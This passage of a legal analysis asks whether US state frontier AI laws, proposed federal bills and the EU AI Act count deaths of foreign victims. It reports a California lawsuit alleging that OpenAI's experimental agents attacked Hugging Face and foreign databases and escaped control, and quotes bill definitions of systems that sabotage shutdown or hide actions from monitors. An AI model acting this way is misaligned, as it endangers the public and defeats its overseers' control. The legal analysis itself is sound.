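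Appeals courts struck down laws of this kind before the pork decision. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the appeals court that covers Illinois blocked parts of an Indiana law on vaping liquids, including rules on the production facilities and security arrangements of manufacturers in other states. It did so even though Indiana had a real interest in the safety of products sold to its residents. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), the appeals court that covers California held that the state could not require royalties on art sold elsewhere just because the seller lived in California. A developer could use this decision to argue that having its headquarters in California does not bring everything it does under the state's law.

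The number of state laws would also help a developer challenge them. The three reporting duties have different deadlines and recipients, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes differences in audits and whistleblower rules. More companies will face this problem as training runs grow. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now, but Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A developer could ask a court to consider the burden if all 50 states imposed similar duties. It could cite *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), in which a federal judge in New York struck down a state law on sexual material online partly because a website owner could not keep New Yorkers off the site.

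New York's law may also discriminate against out-of-state universities. Section 1426 exempts academic research only at accredited colleges and universities "in New York State". A private university in Massachusetts that trained a frontier model and let New Yorkers use it would have to comply, while Columbia would not. Few if any universities can afford to train a model on this scale, so the exemption may never affect anyone. A court could also remove or extend the exemption and leave the rest of the law in force. But courts treat discrimination more severely than any other defect under the dormant Commerce Clause, and no other part of the three laws comes as close to it.

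The argument about foreign victims would probably come up only in an enforcement case. Suppose a California developer learns that its model, acting without human control, could disable a type of water-treatment equipment that only one foreign country uses. An attack could poison hundreds of people there but nobody in the United States. If the company left this risk out of its framework and the attorney general sought a penalty, the company could argue that under *Edgar* the state has no interest to weigh against the cost of compliance.

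### How the states could answer

The states mainly reply that they regulate publishing and reporting by companies that do business with their residents. The laws do not set prices, ban exports or prohibit a company from training a dangerous model. A company that sells in several states must normally follow the rules of each, as Gorsuch wrote in the pork decision. Reporting to an Illinois agency costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. California also regulates conduct within its borders, because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

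The reply to *Edgar* is that counting foreign victims adds almost no burden for developers. To protect Californians, a developer has to test whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen, and the same test covers people in Kenya. Case C would kill most Californians along with most other people, so the duty has a large local benefit even if a court ignores every foreign victim. The local benefit is much smaller in the water-treatment example, but the state could say that it is policing misconduct in San Francisco, as it did in *Diamond Multimedia*, and that a model able to attack one country's equipment may soon be able to attack another's.

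The laws are also similar enough to weaken the complaint about conflicting rules. Davis Wright Tremaine says the three share a template that "has effectively become a national standard". In New York, the new office can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if that standard is at least as strict, and the developer then only has to send New York a copy of each report.

Under current case law, the states have the stronger argument when developers sell to their residents. The laws are weakest where they apply to companies with no customers in the state, and where Illinois auditors check work done elsewhere. A court could deal with both problems by reading the laws to require a connection with the state, without removing foreign victims from the definition.

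### Executive Order 14365 and the lawsuits

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast, he told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant program. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, she listed unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce in her memo as one of the possible grounds for suits.

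The order did not invalidate any state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department first has to refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department then has to sue, and a court has to grant an injunction. The order's legal theory is also open to doubt. Harvard Law Review's online essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes the order as out of step with how the doctrine has developed.

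The referral process started slowly. Commerce was due to publish its list of onerous state laws by March 11, 2026, but still had not done so when the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the order specifically criticized only one state AI law, Colorado's.

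Colorado's law covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and health care, not frontier models. On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, xAI argued under the Commerce Clause that the law regulated conduct in other states because it applied to any system affecting even a single Colorado resident. xAI also argued that the law failed the *Pike* test. Under *Ross*, xAI would have trouble winning the first argument on practical effects alone and would have to show that Colorado directly controlled transactions elsewhere.

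The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later but did not adopt the territorial argument. It argued that the Colorado law violated the Equal Protection Clause, the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. Jenner & Block noted that the department did not mention effects on interstate commerce in its complaint. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

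No court ruled on the constitutional claims. On April 27, the court approved an agreement that temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing the law. In May, the state replaced the law with a narrower one based on notices to consumers. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reported in November that the pause also covered the replacement, and that xAI's motion for an injunction would be due within 28 days after Colorado finished its regulations.

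xAI has brought at least two other suits against state AI laws. It sued over California's requirement that developers disclose information about their training data, and a district court refused to block that law while the case continued. Jenner & Block reported that the case was before the federal appeals court for the western states. In July 2026, xAI sued over a Minnesota ban on tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment claims in that case. The judge denied an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and xAI appealed.

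As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a developer or the federal government suing over the California, New York or Illinois frontier law. One reason may be that New York's and Illinois's laws had not yet taken effect. Developers also have less to gain from a challenge when they already publish much of what the laws require. A suit is probably more likely to start with a First Amendment claim against the duty to publish than with a dispute over foreign victims.

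California's lawsuit against OpenAI could test the state's power over harm elsewhere. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16, 2026, over a July cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental models on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also describes later incidents, including attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

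The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not its frontier act. OpenAI could invoke the presumption against extraterritorial reach, since *Sullivan* concerned the same unfair competition law. Bonta's office could answer that the company ran its tests and made its allegedly misleading statements in California, which would bring the case closer to *Diamond Multimedia*. A ruling on that question would help show how far a California court will let the state act against harm abroad.

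## What the proposed US federal laws would count

A developer could object to a state's frontier law under the dormant Commerce Clause, but that doctrine limits only the states. Congress could therefore require companies to guard against deaths in Kenya without showing a local benefit, and leaving those deaths out of a federal frontier law would be its choice.

By December 2026, the proposals before lawmakers included two House bills from July 2026, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), and a Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had also been showing lawmakers its own draft. No published text or press account contains a rule that only American deaths count.

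### How each text defines the harm

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the state definition of catastrophic risk, including its exclusions and its thresholds of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. Like the state laws, it does not specify where the harm must occur.

In its list of dangerous conduct, the bill requires help with a weapon to be only "not publicly available" rather than "expert-level", and it adds cyber weapons to the weapons covered. A cyberattack that people direct with a model's help normally falls outside the state definitions but could count under the federal one, wherever the victims were.

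Other parts of the bill name the United States. Developers may redact documents to protect "the national security of the United States" and must list their offices in the country. This makes it harder to argue that *people* in the harm clause means only people in America.

The application clause requires a link to the United States. It covers only developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", meaning trade among the states or between the United States and other countries. A Paris company that blocked American users would probably not be covered. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not extend a statute to conduct abroad.

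The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a much lower threshold. A "covered incident" includes conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Economic damage is a broader measure than property damage, since it could include lost wages and business. Some incidents count even without victims, such as when a system sabotages an instruction to shut it down or hides its actions from a monitor.

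Lieu's bill mentions the United States in only two relevant places. It uses American cloud-computing prices to decide which systems cost enough to be covered, and it lets the government investigate "outside the United States" where other law allows. The death clause refers to "individuals" without qualification.

Anthropic's draft bill is private, and public accounts rely on a Politico report of October 16, 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, the creation of a biological weapon, or a model that evaded its developer's control. The accounts don't mention where the harm would have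 to occur.

A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents proposals in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, which has no territorial limit. If the draft follows that recommendation, it probably counts foreign victims too. But it seems to omit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a nerve-gas attack planned with a model's help might not count even if it happened in Chicago.

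The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), would make developers submit their most capable systems to the Department of Energy for testing. The department would estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", which covers loss of control, deception by the system, weaponization, threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets.

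Two of these items have a national limit. For critical infrastructure, the bill borrows the definition in a 2001 statute, which covers systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would be debilitating, so a blackout in Nairobi would not qualify. The weaponization item covers only listed foreign adversaries, designated foreign terrorist organizations and other adversaries of the US government, but their victims can live anywhere.

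### Whom the sponsors say they protect

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act refer to Americans more than the text of their bill does. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, promised that the bill "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk". His co-author Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, spoke of protecting "the public", and another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to protect "people".

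A court would give these statements little weight against the bill's text, and they do not really contradict it. A law that counts everyone's deaths also protects Americans, and members of Congress have good reason to mention their own voters.

Hawley and Blumenthal put the national purpose into the bill's text, which makes it harder to dismiss. One purpose of their testing program is to enable Congress "to safeguard American citizens". Read literally, this would leave out even foreign nationals living in the United States, which the senators probably did not intend. The bill also instructs the Energy Department to help Congress determine whether AI could pose "existential threats to humanity". Hawley spoke publicly of "our national security, civil liberties, and labor protections", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

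Lieu's bill has no statement of purpose, so it offers no similar material for a narrow reading.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws by setting a standard for how safe a model should be. The standard would apply to *very large frontier developers*, companies that over the previous 36 months had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an *independent verification organization*, an outside reviewer licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the reviewer would report on whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

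Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The reviewer has to consider the probability and magnitude of both. All kinds of benefits seem to count, from new medicines to faster office work, but the comparison includes only catastrophic harms, which leaves out fraud and job losses.

The bill does not specify whose benefits or whose risks the reviewer should weigh. Suppose a reviewer could measure both in the same unit and found that a model had benefits of 40 and expected catastrophic losses of 50. People in the United States would receive 30 of the benefits and bear 2 of the losses, or 4 percent, roughly the American share of world population. The table shows the result under each reading of the bill.

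| Whose benefits count | Whose risks count | Benefits | Risks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Everyone's | 40 | 50 | fails |
| Americans' | Everyone's | 30 | 50 | fails |
| Everyone's | Americans' | 40 | 2 | passes |
| Americans' | Americans' | 30 | 2 | passes |

With these invented numbers, the result depends entirely on whose risks count. The text favors counting everyone's, because the test uses the defined term *catastrophic risk*, which covers harm to "people" without specifying where they are. But the definition only determines whether a risk is catastrophic, not how to measure its size. A reviewer could accept that a risk of 200 foreign deaths is catastrophic and still give those deaths less weight than 200 American ones.

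There isn't even a definition of benefits. The test refers to a model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", but this phrase describes the model, not the people who benefit. Since a model in foreign commerce may have customers abroad, benefits to them could plausibly count.

By contrast, White House guidance from 2003, which President Trump ordered reinstated in 2025, tells agencies to focus their regulatory analyses on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and to report effects abroad separately. The guidance does not bind private reviewers, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve each reviewer's methods before granting a license, and might expect the same approach. The Under Secretary could also issue a rule on whether harms abroad count. Without one, two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

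The bill sets no fine for failing the test itself. The reviewer would recommend corrections, the company would publish a summary of the findings, and the Under Secretary could write rules on when corrections are mandatory. If the failure posed an *imminent catastrophic risk*, the reviewer would have 72 hours to refer the company to the Secretary of Commerce.

### When the government could stop a model

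The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would not need a referral, but would have to find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, a present catastrophic risk could be any foreseeable and material risk that exists today, even if an attack is years away. A developer would object that this reading makes the word *imminent* meaningless, and a court would probably require some urgency.

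The Secretary would act in two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
- A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order and challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington. A person who willfully violated an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

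The Secretary could issue an order without finding any danger to Americans. But the bill provides only that the Secretary "may" issue one, so a Secretary could accept that a model threatened people in Kenya and still do nothing. An order could also apply only to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Secretary could protect Americans by cutting off users in one country while the model stayed on sale everywhere else.

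Under the bill, any federal official, including the president, would need an emergency order to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still act on other grounds. In June 2026, US export controls interrupted access to two Anthropic models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Whether the bill would have prevented this depends on the government's reasons for the controls.

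The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Under the death clause, at least 10 people would have to die first. The Secretary could act without any deaths if the system had already resisted shutdown or escaped control.

Anthropic's draft would give the Commerce Department less power than the FRONTIER Act would, because the department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

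The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no emergency power. A developer could not release a system without taking part in the testing program, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking that rule. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could release a system that did badly in the tests.

### Running Cases A and B

For a federal bill, all 200 deaths in Case A are outside the United States, as are 55 of the 60 in Case B.

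| Text | Threshold for deaths | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | counts | counts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | at least 10 killed | number met, cause disputed | number met, cause disputed |
| Anthropic's draft | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | counts if the draft has no territorial limit | counts if the draft has no territorial limit |
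| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | none | probably counts | probably counts |

If Congress added "in the United States" to the first three texts, neither case would meet any threshold. Case B would miss even Lieu's lower threshold, because 5 deaths are only half the number it requires.

Lieu's bill requires that the system's own conduct cause the deaths, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires only that a model "materially contribute" to them. Under Lieu's bill, a developer could therefore argue that the group that released the pathogen caused the deaths, wherever they occurred. The government might avoid this argument by relying on the bill's definition of loss of control, which includes a system that behaves contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context". If the company had instructed its model to refuse such requests and the group got around the instruction, that could meet the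 definition without counting any deaths.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would probably cover both cases for a similar reason, since its definition of loss of control includes a system operating "beyond the scope intended" by its designers. The weaponization item is less certain to apply. If the group in Case A opposed only its own government, it might not be an adversary of the United States, and the State Department could not designate it as a foreign terrorist organization unless it threatened US nationals or US national security.

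### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. The draft used the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) listed Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the labor federation AFL-CIO among the groups that objected.

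The July bill preempts less state law but has no expiry date. States could not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for children. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

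The word "new" is ambiguous, and California could argue that obligations already in force when the bill passes are not new. The sponsors clearly intend the bill to cover such obligations, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets.

The bill could also end the state duties months before the federal ones began. Its preemption section has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework.

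The state and federal harm clauses both count foreign victims, so preemption alone would not exclude them. But if Congress later narrowed the federal clause to American deaths, the July text would prevent states from filling the gap by requiring developers to publish or report on risks to people abroad.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to preempt only *less stringent* state laws, which would change this. If the federal clause then counted only Americans, Illinois could argue that its law was stricter because it counted everyone. The rewrite would need to define "stringent" carefully, because a state law could be stricter about whose harms count but weaker about audits. Trahan's version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.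 Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him.

Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in its framework. Its October draft would, according to Business Today, override state rules in the same three areas as the July bill.

### The bills after the midterm elections

None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and they take control of both chambers in January. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

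The FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee in January (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026).

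Lieu planned to keep pushing the AI Kill Switch Act. wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no step for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal as still an "early, private draft" in November. The News International also mentions a separate Senate draft on catastrophic AI risks by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

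The next Congress may also consider a term that none of these texts uses. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill against "crimes against humanity", meaning the deployment of AI models that destroy civilian populations. The term comes from international law, where it covers crimes against civilians of any nationality. Scott Wiener, the author of California's frontier law, won a House seat in November and has proposed federal safety standards with independent checks.

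President Trump could veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so the new Democratic majorities would need Republican support.

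## How the EU AI Act ties systemic risk to the Union

The American texts count deaths abroad because none of them specifies where the victims have to be. The EU AI Act, by contrast, refers to the Union in its definition of systemic risk, in the main duty to assess that risk, and in several of the European Commission's powers against providers. It is unclear whether a risk to people in Kenya satisfies that wording, and the Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on the Act, has not yet interpreted it.

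### Article 3(65), phrase by phrase

The definition is in point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions. It has four parts:

- A systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It is a risk "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach". *Reach* means roughly how many businesses and people use the models.
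- An alternative follows: "or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
- The risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the chain of businesses that build products on a model and sell them on.

The first and last parts have no link to a territory. The risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon seems to satisfy the first part, even though older models can also give some help. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a risk can be specific to the most advanced models as a matter of degree, and that those models make such weapons much easier to build. A risk satisfies the last part if the dangerous capability carries over into products that other companies build on the model, wherever those companies sell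 them.

The middle two parts of the definition can be read in two ways. On the *market reading*, every systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, and negative effects are only one way of causing that impact. On the *harm reading*, serious negative effects on health, safety or society are enough by themselves.

### Which reading fits the text

The grammar favors the market reading. The first "due to" explains the impact on the Union market, and the second, after "or", most naturally explains the same impact. On the harm reading, the second "due to" would have to explain the risk itself, which makes little sense because a risk comes before its effects. Lawmakers could have produced the harm reading by writing "or having" instead of "or due to".

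The definition could also be read a third way, with "having a significant impact" describing the models, not the risk. The plural "their reach" fits this reading because *risk* is singular. The definition would then cover risks specific to models that have a significant impact on the Union market, wherever the harm occurred, so deaths in Kenya would count if they resulted from such a risk in a model with millions of European users.

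The German version makes this third reading hard to defend, because the risk is the subject of the verb. It also mentions the significant effects on the Union market at the end of the clause, after both causes, so they apply to both causes. All 24 language versions of an EU law have equal authority, and the Court compares them when one is ambiguous.

A compromise text from early 2024 defined "systemic risk at Union level" and required both an impact on the internal market through reach and negative effects on health, safety or society. In the final Act, lawmakers shortened the term and replaced the "and" with "or due to". This broadened the definition by letting the impact on the market come from either reach or negative effects, but a risk must still have that impact.

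Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, offers some support for the harm reading. According to Hacker and colleagues' summary, its examples include major accidents, disruption of public health and safety, and harm to democracy. It also mentions chain reactions that could affect "up to an entire city", without requiring that the city be in the Union. But the Court does not let a recital override an article, and a definition can add a condition that the recital's examples don't mention.

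The purpose clause seems more territorial. In Article 1, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, lawmakers promised a high level of protection "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". This could mean harmful effects that occur in the Union, or harmful effects anywhere from systems that are in the Union. The second meaning would suit a product safety law, since a country may reasonably want products on its market to be safe for everyone. The phrase also covers AI *systems*, which are finished products such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them, so it is weak evidence for either reading of Article 3(65).

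The European Commission has described the concept in both ways. Its public Q&A explains systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models, which sounds like the harm reading. But the Commission also approved a Code of Practice that makes a significant impact on the Union market an essential characteristic of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues also treat market impact as a requirement, but they call it "misguided" because it fits badly with harms such as discrimination and environmental damage. They do not discuss victims outside the Union.

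The market reading is therefore the better one, but it may exclude less than it appears to. Hacker and colleagues argue that large-scale discrimination affects the Union market because it keeps qualified people out of jobs and restricts some groups' access to credit. If those effects are enough, a provider could hardly deny that a pandemic or an attack on banks affects the market. A disaster abroad can also affect the market through trade, travel and supply chains.

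Oddly, this would make a death outside the Union count more or less depending on how much the victim's country trades with the Union. An outbreak that killed 200 people in Switzerland could close borders that hundreds of thousands of people cross to get to work and interrupt deliveries to factories in Germany. The same outbreak in Malawi would have almost no effect on the Union market.

Even under the harm reading, foreign victims would not automatically count. The phrases "public health" and "the society as a whole" have no territorial qualifier, but a provider could argue that EU lawmakers meant the health and society of the Union, just as a developer could argue that *people* in California's law means Californians. The argument is stronger under the EU Act because both the definition and Article 1 mention the Union.

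### What "at Union level" adds

Article 55 places extra duties on providers whose models pose systemic risk. The main one is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The phrase "at Union level" also appears in some, but not all, of the articles on the Commission's powers.

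| Provision | What it covers | Wording about place |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(a) | Provider tests the model, including with simulated attacks | none |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Provider assesses and mitigates systemic risks | "at Union level" |
| Article 90 | Independent scientific panel alerts the Commission | "at Union level" for a concrete risk, none for a model that meets the classification rules |
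| Article 91 | Commission requests documents and information | none |
| Article 92 | Commission evaluates a model | "at Union level" for investigating systemic risks, none for checking compliance |
| Article 93 | Commission requests measures | "at Union level" for mitigating a risk, none for restricting or withdrawing a model |

The phrase "at Union level" could refer to scale, so that a risk must be serious enough to matter to the whole Union and not only to one town or member state. It could also refer to location, which would exclude a risk to people elsewhere, however large. The early 2024 draft suggests a simpler explanation, because its defined term was "systemic risk at Union level" and the later articles just repeated it. When lawmakers shortened the term, they may have left the old wording in those articles without intending a separate test. A provider could reply that a court should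 give effect to every word in the final text.

The difference would matter if the Commission learned of a danger confined to one country outside the EU, such as a model that could disable a type of water-treatment equipment used only there. The Commission could request the provider's documents and check whether the provider had done the required testing. But it could order the provider to mitigate the risk only if it had what Article 93 calls a serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level.

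Article 93 does not repeat that condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. But even if the Commission used this power, it would mainly protect people whose attackers were in the Union, because a group in the affected country could go on using the model there.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended dozens of the AI Act's provisions in July 2026. It did not change Article 3(65), the classification rules, Article 55 or Articles 90 to 93, so the territorial wording is the same as in 2024.

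### Why there is no casualty number

The Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage because it covers a wide range of harms. A threshold of 50 victims makes sense for a nerve-gas attack, but not for a disinformation campaign that undermines an election or for software that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants. The Act also defines risk in general as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, without setting a minimum for either.

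The Act's 10^25 computing threshold measures the model and has no geographical limit. Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that any model above the threshold has them. Under Recital 111, such thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

The US state laws also use computing power to select models, but they then use a casualty threshold to select risks, where the Act relies only on the word "significant". This makes the Act more flexible but less predictable than the state laws. A risk of 30 deaths could qualify if it would cause panic across several countries, while a risk of 500 deaths in a remote place might not.

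A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that capabilities alone should not determine the classification and that the model must also present a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65). Under that reading, a provider could in theory argue that its model endangers only people outside the Union. This argument would rarely work for a general-purpose model, because a capability that threatens people in one country will usually threaten people in Europe too.

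The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* begins with technical measures that do not depend on location, such as the number of parameters and the size of the data set. Later criteria concern reach, and the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The last criterion, the number of registered end users, does not specify where they live. If a model had 500 business customers in the Union and 50 million users in Nigeria, the Nigerian users could therefore count toward designation, though not toward the presumption.

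The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a web page for providers, describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review". Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models the Act presumes to pose systemic risk, but would not change whose harms count.

### Which providers the Act binds

Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that this clause is unchanged. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A provider outside the Union must also appoint an authorized representative inside it to deal with the authorities on its behalf.

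The Act does not bind providers of models that never enter the Union market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals, makes the same point. The Act's rule for companies abroad whose output people use in the Union covers AI systems, not models. If a company sold a model only in the United States, and a group there used it to make a pathogen that killed 200 people in Berlin, the company would have had no duty under the Act to assess that risk.

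EU lawmakers required a connection to the EU market from the start. This avoids a dispute over whether the Act covers developers with no customers in the EU, but it leaves Europeans unprotected against models sold only elsewhere. California's law has the opposite problem, since as written it covers even a developer with no customers in the state.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider also places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk. Since *putting into service* includes a company's own use "in the Union", a Paris laboratory that let only its own engineers use a frontier model might be covered,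 while a San Francisco laboratory doing the same in the United States would probably not be.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a test that depends on who is affected. The uses that can bring a model under the rules include internal processes "affecting the rights of natural persons in the Union". A US company that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Spain could be bound on this basis, but one that screened applicants only in Kenya would not be. This test comes closer to limiting whose harm counts than anything in the New York or California clauses on who is bound.

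The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That fits awkwardly with Article 55, which requires providers to consider risks from a model's development. One way to reconcile them is to read the Act as requiring a provider that plans a European release to assess the earlier stages too, while placing no duties on a provider with no such plans. On that reading, a company could delay some duties by delaying its decision to release, though the Commission would probably resist that argument.

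### How the Code of Practice names the risks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission to explain how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risk. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the Code to July 10, 2025, eight days before the Commission's guidelines on which providers and models the rules cover. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, endorsed the Code on August 1.

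One way a provider identifies risks under the Code's safety chapter is to compile its own list, drawing on risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then has to decide which of these risks are systemic. The Code copies the essential characteristics of systemic risk from Article 3(65), including a significant impact on the Union market, so a provider can remove a risk from the list if it would harm only people outside the Union.

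Second, the provider must always assess four specified risks, whatever its own analysis shows:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior, for example to distort an election.

The descriptions of these four risks do not mention a place. The biological risk, for example, concerns how far a model lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the harm they could do. Since the Code treats all four as systemic, a provider does not first have to show that a particular pathogen would affect the Union market. Hacker and colleagues also read the list as risks that always qualify.

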